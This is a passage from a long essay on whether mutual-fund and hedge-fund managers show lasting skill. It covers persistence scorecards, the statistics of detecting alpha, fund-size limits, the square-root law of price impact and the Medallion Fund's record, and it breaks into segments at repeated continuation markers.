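S&P Dow Jones Indices publishes the best-known running counts, including the Persistence Scorecard, which counts how many of the funds in the top half of their category in one year stay there in every later year. Of 334 large-cap American funds in the top half in 2021, only 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years. If each year were a coin toss, 6.25% would have. Ganti and colleagues take this as evidence that outperformance tends to come from luck.

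The gap between those two percentages is only 15 funds against an expected 21, which would be an ordinary result even if each fund's performance were independent. Most of the decline happened in a single year. In 2022, 59% of the group stayed in the top half, but only 7% were still there after 2023. Technology shares fell hard in 2022 and led the market in 2023, so funds that had done well by avoiding them probably dropped in the ranking together. The scorecard also reports that none of 164 top-quarter funds stayed in the top quarter for four more years, but this is even weaker evidence, because luck alone would have left fewer than one on average.

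The same scorecard also shows that 49% of the 338 large-cap funds in the top half in 2023 stayed there for both of the next two years, against 25% expected by chance. Style is again a likely explanation for this apparent persistence. The S&P 500 beat the indices of smaller companies in 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026, *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*), so a fund that favored the largest companies could keep its rank without any new insight. *The Limits of Performance Persistence* (genuineimpact) points out that the scorecard does not separate the effects of style, market conditions and fees from managers' ability.

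Longer periods should reduce the role of luck, but they don't remove the effect of investment style. Among small-cap funds in the top quarter over the five years to 2020, 58% fell to the bottom quarter over the next five. If the rankings were pure luck, at most about a quarter would have. This reversal suggests that the rankings mainly reflected which kind of small company investors favored.

For large-cap funds, the five-year figures show slightly more persistence than Ganti and colleagues suggest. They say that half of the funds in the earlier top half should repeat by chance, and only 40% did. But a quarter of those funds had closed, merged or changed style, so they could not be counted in either half. Among those still in the category, 53% were in the top half again, compared with 42% of the surviving funds from the earlier bottom half. Style or fees could account for this slight persistence.

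The strongest case for persistence comes from high-yield bond funds, which lend to companies with weak credit. Of 38 such funds in the top quarter over the five years to 2020, 18 were there again over the next five. That is 47%, against at most 25% by chance, and would be very unlikely if the funds' results were independent. But it is the best result from nine categories, and it need not reflect good judgment about borrowers. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, found that the gap between good and bad accounts is about a fifth as wide for bonds as for stocks. A bond fund can therefore rank higher year after year because it charges a low fee, or because it lends to riskier companies while those loans pay off.

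All these figures rank funds against similar funds, not against the market. In 2025, 79% of large-cap funds trailed the S&P 500, so most of the funds in the top half trailed it too. A manager could stay in the top half for a decade without ever beating an index fund.

S&P's separate SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active) scorecards compare funds with the market. In the first half of 2026, 67% of large-cap American funds trailed the S&P 500, while 74% of mid-cap and 69% of small-cap funds trailed their own indices. Only 38% of emerging-market funds and 35% of international small-company funds trailed theirs. Those markets may be easier to beat because fewer analysts study them, but six months is too short a time to tell.

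Fees explain much of the long-run underperformance of bond funds, but less of that of stock funds. Over the ten years to 2025, 73% of bond mutual funds trailed their benchmarks after fees, compared with 38% before fees. For stock funds, the figures were 87% and 71%.

In May 2026 Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley argued, in a study supported by the Active Managers Council of the Investment Adviser Association, an American trade group, that the SPIVA scorecard makes active managers look much worse than they are. They compare active funds with real index funds instead of a costless index, weight each fund by its assets, and credit a closed fund with its performance while it was open instead of counting it as a failure (Investment Adviser Association, *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States*, 2026). These changes reduce the share of American stock investment that trailed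 over 20 years from 92% of funds to 55% of assets, according to Financial Planning's *Investment scorecard 'systematically' understates active performance, study says*. For bonds over ten years, the share falls from 71% to 37%.

S&P replied that it deliberately counts funds rather than assets, because active managers claim to beat the market and that claim doesn't depend on a fund's size. Robin Powell, who works for a firm that sells index portfolios, draws on an analysis by Jeffrey Ptak of the research company Morningstar. Ptak accepts the comparison with real index funds but doubts the other changes. The largest 1% of funds hold about 34% of the assets and charge roughly half as much as the smallest quarter of funds, so asset-weighted results partly reflect investors' choice of cheap funds. And when a fund closes, its investors have to move their money elsewhere, often at a cost.

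The critics seem right that counting every fund equally exaggerates how badly the money in active funds did. Sharpe's arithmetic applies to dollars, and it suggests that when fees are low, assets should be split about evenly between funds that beat the market and funds that don't. But a figure of 55% isn't evidence of widespread skill, since managers choosing stocks at random and charging low fees would also produce it. Neither side's count shows whether the same managers kept beating the market.

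### How many years skill takes to show

Most of these tests struggle because a manager's record is short compared with the noise in it. A simple formula shows how short. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so the standard error of a manager's average alpha is its volatility divided by √years. Dividing average alpha by this error gives the t-statistic:

t = information ratio × √years

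Researchers usually require a t-statistic of about 2. A manager with a ratio of 0.3 needs (2 / 0.3)², or about 44 years, to reach it. A ratio of 0.5 takes 16 years, a ratio of 1 takes four, and a ratio of 2 takes one.

Even 44 years of returns would not be enough to identify a skilled manager with an annual information ratio of 0.3 with confidence. Her expected t-statistic would be only 2 by then, and bad luck would leave about half of such managers below that. A client who searches through 1,000 unskilled managers will also find about 23 with a t-statistic above 2. To keep the chance of selecting even one unskilled manager below 5%, he would have to require a t-statistic of about 3.9. The expected t-statistic of a manager with a ratio of 0.3 takes about 168 years to reach that level.

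The same reasoning gives a skill chain for markets, comparable to the one for chess. Let managers A and B have equally volatile alphas and independent luck, and let the contest be who has the higher alpha over a year. In units of that volatility, A's average lead is the gap between their information ratios. The luck in the difference has a standard deviation of √2, because it combines the luck of two people. So

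probability that A beats B = Φ(gap in ratios / √2)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Φ reaches 75% at 0.674, so one step of the chain needs a gap of 0.674 × √2, or about 0.95. Over ten years luck partly averages out, and the gap needed falls to 0.95 / √10, or about 0.30.

We can use this to roughly estimate how deep the contest among mutual fund managers is. If true alphas have a standard deviation of 1.25 points, as Fama and French estimate, and the typical volatility of alpha is 5 points, then information ratios have a standard deviation of 0.25. A manager two standard deviations above average therefore has an information ratio 1 higher than a manager two standard deviations below. That gap is about one step of the chain if the contest lasts a year and three if it lasts ten. Given the uncertainty in Fama and French's estimate, the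 ten-year figure could be anywhere from two to nearly five steps, compared with about 14 for chess.

Real managers often own the same stocks, so they share some of their luck. This shared luck cancels when we compare them. If the correlation between their alphas is 0.5, a one-year step requires a gap of only 0.67, and the chain would be about 40% longer, but still short.

A much better trader would stand out quickly by the same measure. After one year, someone with an information ratio of 2 would be two steps above an equally volatile rival with no skill, and after ten years more than six. The mutual fund studies show little sign of anyone that good. However, they cover only managers who run public funds, and they measure skill as a percentage of the sum each manager invests.

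## How size and price impact limit what skill can earn

*Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* compares a manager who beats the market by 10% with $1 million to one who beats it by 1% with $10 billion. The first makes $100,000 from her skill and the second makes $100 million, yet the first ranks higher by percentage return. Large sums are harder to invest well because bigger orders move prices more. A very good manager whose clients keep sending her money may therefore end up with ordinary percentage returns.

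### Why a skilled manager's clients may gain nothing

Berk and Green (2004) turned this idea into a model of the fund industry in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*. In their model, managers differ in ability, and each manager's alpha falls as her fund grows. Investors learn about her ability from past returns and move money into any fund they expect to beat an index fund of the same risk.

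Suppose a manager earns a gross alpha of 5% on her first dollar, loses 1 percentage point of alpha for every $1 billion she invests, and charges a 1% fee.

| Fund size | Gross alpha | Clients' alpha after the fee | Total profit before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4% | 3% | $40 million |
| $2.5 billion | 2.5% | 1.5% | $62.5 million |
| $4 billion | 1% | 0% | $40 million |
| $5 billion | 0% | −1% | $0 |

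At $1 billion her clients beat the market by 3 points, so investors add money until the fund reaches $4 billion, where the fee equals her entire alpha and clients do no better than in an index fund. A more talented manager whose alpha starts at 9% grows to $8 billion, and her clients also end up with zero alpha after fees. Neither net nor gross returns distinguish the two managers, since both now have a gross alpha of 1%. The only visible difference is that the first collects $40 million a year in fees and the second $80 million.

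In the model, nobody knows a manager's ability at the start, including the manager. Suppose investors think she is a 5% manager, and then her $4 billion fund has an excellent year. They raise their estimate to 6% and invest another $1 billion, which brings her expected net alpha back to zero. The excellent year was evidence of skill, but it doesn't predict another one. So the low persistence that Carhart and others found could exist in an industry full of skilled managers, as long as investors chase good performance quickly enough.

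A fund closed to outsiders would stop growing much earlier. Its owners want the largest total profit, which in this example comes at $2.5 billion. Beyond that size, extra money reduces the profit on existing trades by more than it earns. In general, if alpha is a − bq for a fund of size q, the most profitable size is a/2b and the profit is a²/4b. The 9% manager's most profitable size is $4.5 billion, and her profit is $202.5 million, more than three times that of the 5% manager. Medallion, which is closed to outsiders and caps its size, seems to follow this logic.

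A public fund can reach the same profit by investing some of its money passively. The 5% manager could accept $6.25 billion, manage $2.5 billion of it actively and put the rest in an index. Her 1% fee would bring in $62.5 million, and her clients would still break even. Berk and Green use this to explain why successful funds often look more like the index as they grow.

Berk and Green chose a distribution of ability that made their model roughly match how long funds survive and how strongly money follows returns. In that distribution, the average manager has an alpha of 6.5% on the first dollar, and about 80% of managers could beat a 1.5% fee on it. These figures depend on the model being right, since nobody observed the first-dollar alphas. Fama and French estimated a much smaller spread of skill, but the two results are compatible because theirs describes managers at the sizes their funds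 had actually reached.

Fama and French's results do conflict with the model in another way, because their typical fund trailed its benchmark after fees, whereas in the model clients should break even. This may be because investors give active managers too much money. On a technical point, Farnsworth (2025) argues in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* that Berk and Green mishandle how gains and losses on a fund's investments change its size, which can move it away from the best size. His alternative model still produces a link between performance and flows.

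### Measuring skill in dollars

If the model is even roughly right, researchers should measure skill by the money managers take out of the market. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen call this value added, and calculate it by multiplying a fund's gross alpha by its size. They give the example of Peter Lynch, whose gross alpha in his first five years running Fidelity's Magellan fund was 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five years it was 0.2% a month, on assets that eventually passed $10 billion. His skill as measured by alpha fell by nine-tenths, even though his value added rose from under $1 million a month to over $20 million.

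Berk and van Binsbergen applied the measure to about 6,000 American stock funds, including those that invest abroad, from 1977 to 2011. The average fund added $3.2 million a year in 2000 dollars. The median fund lost $20,000 a month, and only 43% of funds added value, so the average depends on a minority of large, successful funds. A fund at the 99th percentile added $7.8 million a month.

To test persistence, they sorted funds into tenths by how confident one could be that each fund's value added so far was positive, then followed each tenth for periods of three to ten years. The top tenth did best over every period, adding around $2 million a month. Sorting by total fees collected separated good funds from bad slightly better than sorting by past value added, as one would expect if investors can recognize good managers and give them more money.

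This is better evidence of lasting skill than any study of percentage returns, but it has weaknesses. The benchmark was a mix of Vanguard index funds that investors could have bought at the time, with returns measured after Vanguard's charges. An active fund therefore gets credit for spreading its clients' money across many stocks, which accounts for about half of the average value added. Differences in value added persist when Berk and van Binsbergen remove this credit. They found that the average fund's clients roughly broke even against the Vanguard benchmark, as the model predicts, so the conflict with Fama and French partly depends on the choice of benchmark.

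Dollar figures are also very noisy for large funds. One percentage point of luck in a $10 billion fund is worth $100 million, about thirty times what the average fund adds in a year. Some of the 57% of funds with negative value added were probably unlucky. Barras, Gagliardini and Scaillet (2022), in *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry*, corrected for bias in estimates of individual funds and found that most funds add value. They also found that managers with the best ideas tend to have the most trouble using them on a large scale. If so, alpha on the first dollar overstates how much more the best managers can earn than the rest.

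### Does size really hurt returns?

The argument depends on alpha falling with size, which is hard to show. Comparing large funds with small ones doesn't work, because better managers tend to have larger funds. Following the same fund over time creates a different bias. A fund grows after a lucky year, so its lucky returns come while it is still small, and growth seems to reduce alpha even if it doesn't.

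Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, studied 3,126 American stock funds using a method designed to avoid both biases. They estimated that an extra $100 million lowers a fund's gross return by 2.5 basis points a year, but they could not rule out that the true effect was zero. The slope in the worked example above is four times as steep. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021), in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance*, instead use Morningstar's star ratings. Two funds with nearly equal records can fall on either side of a cutoff and get different ratings, and the one with more stars then attracts much more money. Pástor and colleagues report that, in an early version of the study, this extra money did not measurably hurt returns.

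These results make it hard to explain every manager's ordinary returns by fund size. The median fund in Pástor and colleagues' data had roughly $260 million, and their estimate implies that a fund of that size loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of return a year to its size. If its manager had a 5% alpha on the first dollar, her clients would still be far ahead of the market. So either most managers of small funds have little skill, or something other than the size of their own fund offsets it.

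Pástor and colleagues found evidence that the size of the whole active fund industry may limit what each fund earns. They measured size as the share of the American stock market that active funds own, which rose from 2.4% in 1979 to 16.8% in 2011. Each extra percentage point was associated with a fall in a typical fund's gross return of almost 40 basis points a year in data from 1993 on, and about 20 over the full period. The effect was stronger for funds that trade a lot or hold small companies, as expected if the cause is many funds trying to buy the same stocks.

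This would also explain why managers' growing skill has not improved their results. Pástor and colleagues measure skill as the alpha a manager would earn on her first dollar if no other active funds existed. For the average fund, it rose by about 2.2 percentage points of annual return between 1979 and 2011. Over the same period the industry grew by 14.4 percentage points. If each point lowers a typical fund's annual return by 20 basis points, that growth would have lowered it by nearly 3 percentage points. Newer funds seem to be more skilled. Funds up to three years old beat those more than ten years old by 0.9% a year before fees.

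Adams, Hayunga and Mansi (2022), in *Scale and Performance in Active Management are Not Negatively Related*, attribute the industry result to errors in 168 of 332,516 observations, mostly from the year 2000. They found no effect of industry size after 2001. Pástor, Stambaugh and colleagues (2021) had already replied to a draft of this critique in *Diseconomies of Scale in Active Management*. Half of the 168 observations belong to the Growth Fund of America, then the largest active fund in the country, and are unlikely to be errors. The industry result held when they removed about 3% of the data as possibly faulty, and even when they dropped the most extreme quarter of returns. With a refined method developed by Zhu, who co-wrote the reply, the effect of a fund's own size became statistically significant too.

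The reply seems right about the data errors. But there is only one American fund industry to study, and it grew while computers became cheap and hedge funds multiplied. Pástor and colleagues' result held up when they allowed for a steady trend over time, which helps but doesn't rule out every other change in the period. The figure of 20 to 40 basis points is best treated as a rough guide.

### The square-root law of price impact

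Studies of individual trades give a much clearer picture of how size raises costs. When an investor splits a large order into pieces and buys them one after another, the price rises on average by

relative price move = c × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

where c is a constant close to 1. Suppose $100 million of a company's shares change hands on a normal day, the price has a daily volatility of 2%, and c is 0.84. An order for $1 million raises the price by about 0.17%. An order for $4 million raises it by 0.34%, so four times the money moves the price only twice as far. The earlier example of the medical-device maker assumed that each extra share moves the price by the same amount, which underestimates the impact of small orders relative to large ones.

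*The "double" square-root law* (2025) describes the square-root law of price impact as one of the most robust regularities found in 30 years of research on markets. Until recently, most of the evidence came from the private records of particular hedge funds, which might not be typical. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), Sato and Kanazawa used data on every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated each run of purchases or sales by the same trader as one large order, then estimated for each stock the power of order size that best fits the price move, where a power of 0.5 is a square root.

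They made 2,299 such estimates, counting a stock twice if it traded both before and after a change to the exchange's system in 2015. The average was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To test whether this spread reflected real differences between stocks, they simulated a market in which the power is exactly 0.5 for every stock. The same procedure also gave an average of 0.489 there, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so nearly all of the variation between stocks could be measurement error. Separate estimates for 1,293 active traders averaged 0.493, and most of the differences between traders also looked like noise.

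One explanation is that few people are willing to sell just above the current price, and more are willing to sell at higher prices. Suppose there are 1,000 shares for sale one cent above the current price, 2,000 at two cents above, 3,000 at three cents above and so on. A buyer would have to buy 55,000 shares to raise the price by 10 cents, and 210,000, nearly four times as many, to raise it by 20 cents.

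Another possible explanation is that a large purchase suggests the buyer knows something, so other traders raise their prices. *The "double" square-root law* gives evidence from Tokyo for a more mechanical cause. Each small piece of an order moves the price by an amount roughly proportional to the square root of its size, and the effect fades with the square root of time. Together these patterns produce the square-root law for the whole order. If the cause is mechanical, a trader can't avoid price impact by picking better investments. She may still reduce it by placing her orders more skillfully, because the constant c can differ between traders even if the square-root relationship holds for all of them.

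### Why doubling an edge can multiply profit by eight

The square-root law determines how much a trader should buy when she expects a price to rise. Let m be the rise that she correctly expects, as a fraction of the price, and Q the size of her order in dollars. If she pays the final price for the whole order, as in the earlier example, the cost per dollar is k√Q, where k is c × daily volatility / √(daily volume). Her profit is

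Q × (m − k√Q)

This is largest when k√Q equals two-thirds of m. She should therefore keep buying until price impact has used up two-thirds of the expected rise. Solving for the order and the profit gives

best order = 4m² / 9k²

best profit = 4m³ / 27k²

A trader's most profitable order size grows with the square of her edge, and her profit grows with the cube of her edge. If her edge doubles, she makes twice as much on each dollar and can invest four times as many dollars, so her profit is eight times as large. For the stock above, with a daily volume of $100 million, the numbers are as follows.

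| Expected rise | Best order | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $1.0 million | $820 |
| 0.5% | $3.9 million | $6,600 |
| 1% | $15.7 million | $52,000 |
| 2% | $63 million | $420,000 |

The exact amounts depend on simplifying assumptions. The trader earns more if she pays the average price during her purchase instead of the final one, and less if selling also moves the price against her. The cubic relationship still holds in either case, as long as costs per dollar grow with the square root of trade size.

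Small differences in skill can therefore produce very large differences in income. If the trade costs $5,000 to research, a trader with an edge below about 0.46% can't recover that cost, while a trader with an edge of 1% makes ten times as much as she spent. Judged by profits alone, she might seem far more skilled than a trader who just breaks even, although her predictions are only about twice as good. A moderately better trader could also earn a lot in a market where most professionals earn almost nothing.

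This growth can't continue indefinitely. The most basic limit is the mispricing, because even a trader who knows exactly what a stock is worth can't gain more per share than the gap between its price and its value. For trades that last a day, the size of price moves also limits the average edge. If returns follow a bell curve, a stock with 2% daily volatility moves by about 1.6% on an average day, so even perfect foresight couldn't give an average edge above that. A trader with a 0.4% edge could double it only twice. Liquidity is another limit. The most profitable order for a 2% edge is already 63% of a normal day's trading volume, and for a 4% edge it would be two and a half days' volume.

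Rivals reduce the profit further, because price impact depends on everyone's combined orders. In the 1% case, one trader alone stops buying at $15.7 million. If many traders make the same prediction and each keeps buying as long as it is profitable, their combined orders reach $35 million and the profit disappears. This is probably the main reason the size of the industry seems to matter more than the size of a typical fund. A trader whose predictions are unlike anyone else's can keep much more of the profit from them.

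### How much money there is to win

Skilled traders' profits come mostly from other investors, so the total is limited. The best-known related estimate, in *Presidential Address* (French, 2008), is of how much investors spend trying to beat the American stock market. French added up mutual fund and hedge fund fees, institutions' investment costs and trading costs, then subtracted what everyone would have paid to hold the market passively. From 1980 to 2006 the difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value each year, and in 2006 it was about $102 billion.

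The share hardly changed over 27 years, although its components did. The cost of trading fell from 146 basis points per dollar traded to 11, but investors traded far more, moved from holding stocks directly to paying for mutual funds, and began to pay large hedge fund fees. At the end of 2022, American stocks were worth about $40 trillion. At 0.67% of that value, investors would spend roughly $270 billion a year, though the growth of cheap index funds has probably lowered the rate.

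French's figure measures what people spend to compete, which is a good guide to what they could win only if the two amounts are roughly equal, as they are for researchers in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. He deliberately leaves out transfers between investors, such as one fund's gain from another fund's bad trade, which are what a better trader would collect. For mutual funds, these transfers seem to be smaller than the fees. If true alphas before fees have a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points a year, as Fama and French estimate, the winners' gains come to about 0.5% of all the money in funds. Funds held about a third of a $15.5 trillion market in 2006, so those gains would be roughly $26 billion a year. Berk and van Binsbergen's average implies a similar scale. Their roughly 6,000 funds would have added only $19 billion a year in total, after subtracting the losers' losses, even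 if all of them had operated at once.

The square-root law can also be used to estimate what a trader much better than any of these managers could earn. In 2006 investors traded American shares worth about 1.7 times the value of the market, or $27 trillion. If every stock behaved like the one in the table, a single trader with an independent 1% edge in all of them every day would have made about $14 billion that year. Perfect foresight of the next day's prices would earn more than ten times as much by the same estimate, mostly on days with large moves. But on about one day in five, the best order in a given stock would be larger than the stock's normal daily volume, and the Tokyo data don't show how such orders would affect prices. Other investors also wouldn't keep trading as before against someone who always won. The estimate leaves out bonds, currencies, commodities and foreign shares,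 as well as mispricings that take months or years to correct.

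## The Medallion Fund's record and how it was produced

Renaissance Technologies does not publish the Medallion Fund's results. It closed the fund to new outside money in 1993 and now runs it for its employees and a few people close to the firm. Most of what is publicly known about the returns comes from an appendix to *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Wall Street Journal reporter Gregory Zuckerman's book about Renaissance and its founder, the mathematician Jim Simons. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, analyzed the figures later that year in a short paper, *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* The table gives the main results for 1988 to 2018. They come from LeCompte's summary in *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?*, except for the count of losing years, which comes from Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of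 the Medallion Fund's Success*.

| | Before fees | After fees |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual return | 66.1% | 39.2% |
| Volatility | 31.7 points | 20.3 points |
| Losing years | 0 of 31 | 1 of 31 |

Zuckerman drew on the fund's annual reports and on its investors, so the returns after fees are probably about right. He estimated the returns before fees, and those estimates depend on how much the firm charges. Hedge funds traditionally charge 2% of assets and 20% of profits. Medallion charges 5% of assets and, since 2002, 44% of the remaining profit. Rekenthaler (2017), in *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other*, calculates that a 71.8% gross return falls to 66.8% after the first fee and to 37.4% after the second. Since nearly all the investors now work for the firm, these fees mostly move money between insiders, and the gross return is the better measure of what the fund takes from other traders.

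Other accounts don't always match Zuckerman's. For 2016, Rekenthaler gives a return of 25% after fees on $3.5 billion, while Zuckerman gives 35.6% on $9.5 billion. An error of that size would matter for estimating the fund's income, but not for judging whether it beat the market.

Cornell calculated that $100 growing at Medallion's gross return for 31 years would have become almost $400 million. No investor earned that, because the fund pays out nearly all its profits each year. If the $20 million it held in 1988 had grown at that rate, it would have reached $80 trillion by 2018, which is about what the world produced in a year. A consultant who spoke to Whyte described Medallion as a technology business that needs little capital, closer to the high-speed trading firms than to an ordinary investment fund, and percentage returns on capital make such a business look better than it is.

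Medallion's dollar gains are more informative than its percentage returns. investingLive's *Not even the greatest hedge fund in history dodged the rout in March* (2020) puts the fund's total gains at $100 billion, and Zuckerman's table adds up to slightly more. In 2018 the fund made 76% on about $10 billion, or $7.6 billion. That is more than fifty times what a mutual fund at the 99th percentile added per year by Berk and van Binsbergen's measure, which was about $94 million in 2000 dollars, or roughly $140 million in 2018 dollars.

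Earning fifty times the profit takes less than four times the edge if profit grows with the cube of a trader's edge, as the square-root law of price impact implies. Medallion also makes far more bets than a mutual fund, so the difference in accuracy per bet may be smaller still.

### Luck, risk and fraud

Medallion's gross annual return averaged about 63 percentage points above the risk-free rate. Dividing by the volatility of 31.7 points gives a Sharpe ratio of about 2, and 31 years at that ratio give a t-statistic of about 11. If 100,000 funds with no skill had all traded for 31 years, the luckiest would have had a t-statistic of a little over 4. After fees, Medallion's is still about 10.

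People picked out Medallion in hindsight, as they did Bill Miller's fund, but picking the best of 100,000 funds would explain a t-statistic of only 4, and Medallion's is 11. These figures assume that returns follow a bell curve, which is not quite true, but no plausible correction would explain the difference.

The ratio of 2 probably understates how steady the fund became. Much of the measured volatility comes from two poor early years and a few years of very high returns, such as 2008, when the fund made 152% before fees. In Zuckerman's table, gross returns from 2010 to 2018 were between 57% and 89% every year. They averaged 72% with a volatility of about 11 percentage points, a ratio of more than 6.

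On the skill chain for markets, a ratio of 2 puts Medallion about two steps above a manager with zero alpha over one year and about seven steps above over ten years. With the ratio from 2010 to 2018, it would be about seven steps above over one year and more than twenty over ten. All of human chess spans about 14 steps. The comparison with chess is loose because a chess chain has real players on every step, while we know little about which managers fall between Medallion and the average.

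A reward for taking risks doesn't explain the record either. Cornell estimated that the fund's exposure to the stock market was about −1.0, so it tended to do best when shares fell. Most investors would accept a lower return from an asset that gains in a crash. Copying that exposure with index products would have lost around 4% a year on average, so Medallion's alpha was about 70%, slightly more than its return.

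Thirty-one annual returns are too few to measure this exposure precisely, and they don't show that the fund was always betting against shares. Zuckerman reports that researchers at the firm thought investors were most predictable under stress. A fund that buys from panicking sellers at good prices would earn the most in crashes, even if it never forecast one.

Fraud was a reasonable suspicion after 2008, when Bernard Madoff's similarly smooth returns turned out to be invented. According to Fortune (2024), Simons said that American regulators then studied Renaissance and found nothing. The fund's structure is better evidence than his own account. A scheme like Madoff's needs new investors' money to pay the old ones, whereas Renaissance returned its outside investors' money and kept making large payouts. Its owners also later agreed to pay billions of dollars in extra tax on Medallion's profits,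 which they would be unlikely to do if the profits were invented.

### A small edge used many times

The most useful clue to how the fund works is Robert Mercer's reported remark that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its trades. The investment researcher Richard Grinold published a rule in 1989 that explains how such a small edge can produce such steady results:

information ratio = accuracy × √(number of independent bets a year)

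Accuracy here means the correlation between a trader's forecasts and what happens. To derive the rule for even-money bets, suppose each bet wins or loses $1 and wins with probability p. The average gain per bet is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which for a hit rate of 50.75% is 1.5 cents. The standard deviation of one bet is almost exactly $1. Over N independent bets, the expected gain is 0.015 × N, but the standard deviation grows only to √N because wins and losses partly cancel. The ratio of expected gain to standard deviation is therefore 0.015 × √N.

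| Independent bets a year | Ratio at a 50.75% hit rate, before costs |
|---|---|
| 250 (one each trading day) | 0.24 |
| 18,000 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 15 |

Someone who made one such bet a day would have a record like a typical mutual fund manager's. If she made 100,000 a year with the same accuracy, she would almost never have a losing year.

Cornell compared Medallion with an imaginary investor who always knows whether American shares or Treasury bills will do better over the next month, and who holds the better one. This investor turns $100 into about $331,000, far less than Medallion's hypothetical $400 million, because she makes only twelve decisions a year, all between the same two assets, and doesn't borrow.

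Medallion reportedly makes millions of trades, yet its ratio was far below 15, probably because its trades aren't independent. If a model buys shares in twenty software companies because of the same signal, it is making something closer to one large bet than to twenty small ones. At Mercer's hit rate, a ratio of 2 corresponds to about 18,000 independent bets a year, or 70 per trading day, and Medallion's ratio from 2010 to 2018 corresponds to nearly 200,000 a year.

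The table leaves out trading costs, which are a serious problem at this hit rate. Suppose a typical position moves by 2% before the fund closes it. The expected gain before costs, 1.5% of that move, is 3 basis points. Buying and then selling cost 22 basis points at French's average for 2006, so an investor with ordinary costs would have lost money on Medallion's predictions.

Mercer's figure is also hard to reconcile with the fund's income. Medallion earned about $4.4 billion in 2006, according to Zuckerman's table. To earn that at 3 basis points per dollar, it would have had to open and close positions worth nearly $15 trillion. That means $29 trillion of buying and selling, more than all trading in American shares that year. Medallion also traded foreign shares, currencies and commodities, but $29 trillion still seems too high. Probably its average win was larger than its average loss,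 or it bet more when its odds were better, or Mercer was talking about individual orders instead of whole positions. His remark reached Zuckerman through a friend, so it is weak evidence for an exact number, but the general mechanism doesn't depend on one.

### Data, one model and a staff that stays

Patterns this weak are hard to find. A researcher needs (2 / 0.015)², or about 18,000, independent observations to distinguish a hit rate of 50.75% from a coin toss with a t-statistic of 2. With one observation per trading day for one asset, that takes about 70 years. Anyone searching through many candidate patterns needs a stricter threshold and so even more data. Even a brilliant analyst with thirty years of closing prices for wheat couldn't have established that such a pattern exists.

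Renaissance was early to collect the data that make its trading possible. In the 1980s, according to Zuckerman, Simons's colleague Sandor Straus gathered prices from throughout the trading day and removed the errors, at a time when most traders kept only opening and closing prices. Staff also copied old interest rates by hand at the Federal Reserve's office in New York.

The firm then made the unusual choice to pool its data in a single model of everything the fund traded, instead of using separate models for bonds, currencies and so on. The mathematician Henry Laufer argued for this in the early 1990s. If 100 assets share a pattern but move independently, researchers can collect 18,000 daily observations of it in less than nine months, instead of the 70 years it would take with one asset. Real assets move together to some extent, which makes the gain smaller but still large. A single model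 also means that an improvement found by one researcher helps everyone else's trades.

Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who later ran the firm, came from IBM, where they had worked on speech recognition and machine translation. There they let computers find statistical regularities in large amounts of language, with little attention to grammar, and they applied the same method to share prices. Their first stock-trading system lost money. By Zuckerman's account, a young programmer named David Magerman eventually found the errors responsible, including a fixed value for the S&P 500 where the code should have used the current one.

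PWL Capital (2020) dates Medallion's takeoff to 1995, when this system began to work. Percentage returns were high before then, including 93% before fees in 1994, but stocks gave the fund thousands of new things to bet on and room for much more money. According to Zuckerman's table, annual profits rose from about $260 million in 1994 to $2.4 billion in 2000.

Outsiders know less about how the fund executes its trades. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University who commented on Cornell's paper, told Whyte that Renaissance must have found a way to keep its costs very low, though he called this a surmise. The arithmetic above supports him, since an edge of a few basis points is profitable only if trading costs are smaller. This makes skill at prediction hard to separate from skill at trading cheaply in Medallion's results. A rival with the same forecasts but average costs might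 have concluded that the forecasts were worthless.

Harvey also stresses that employees rarely leave Renaissance. Researchers who change firms take their ideas with them, and competitors who trade on those ideas use up the profit. Renaissance binds its employees to secrecy by contract and has gone to court to protect its methods. It also pays employees extremely well, partly by letting them invest in a fund closed to everyone else. Two researchers who left for the hedge fund Millennium in 2003 reportedly made large profits there until Renaissance sued and the two firms settled. If so, their knowledge was valuable and at least partly useful at another firm, which would make secrecy an important reason that Renaissance's profits lasted.

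### Borrowed money and the tax case

Medallion borrows heavily. Zuckerman told Whyte that cheap and plentiful borrowing was an overlooked key to its returns. He writes in his book that rivals typically held about $7 of investments for each dollar of their own, while Medallion could hold $12.50, and close to $20 when opportunities were especially good.

At leverage of 12.5 to 1, a 66% return on the fund's own money is only about 5% on everything it holds, ignoring interest, and volatility falls from 31.7 percentage points to about 2.5. If Medallion had been able to borrow only as much as its rivals, its average return would have been about 37%. The 66% return is therefore a poor measure of how mispriced the market is.

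Borrowing doesn't explain the fund's steadiness, though, because it raises average return and volatility in the same proportion, which leaves the Sharpe ratio about the same. A fund with a ratio of 0.5 that borrowed enough to average 66% would have a volatility of about 126 points and would probably lose everything within a few years. Lenders were willing to finance Medallion because its returns were so consistent. The borrowing was still dangerous. In August 2007, when many computer-driven funds sold similar positions at once, Medallion lost about a fifth of its value in a few days, by Zuckerman's account. It recovered before the end of the year, so the annual figures don't show the loss.

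Medallion did much of its borrowing through basket options. A bank bought a collection of securities in its own name and traded them on instructions from Renaissance, while Medallion held an option whose value followed the collection's. Unlike ordinary borrowing, this let the fund hold more securities per dollar of its own money than the usual rules allowed, and it limited the fund's loss on each option to the price it had paid. This arrangement gives a trader some protection from the forced selling that Shleifer and Vishny describe.

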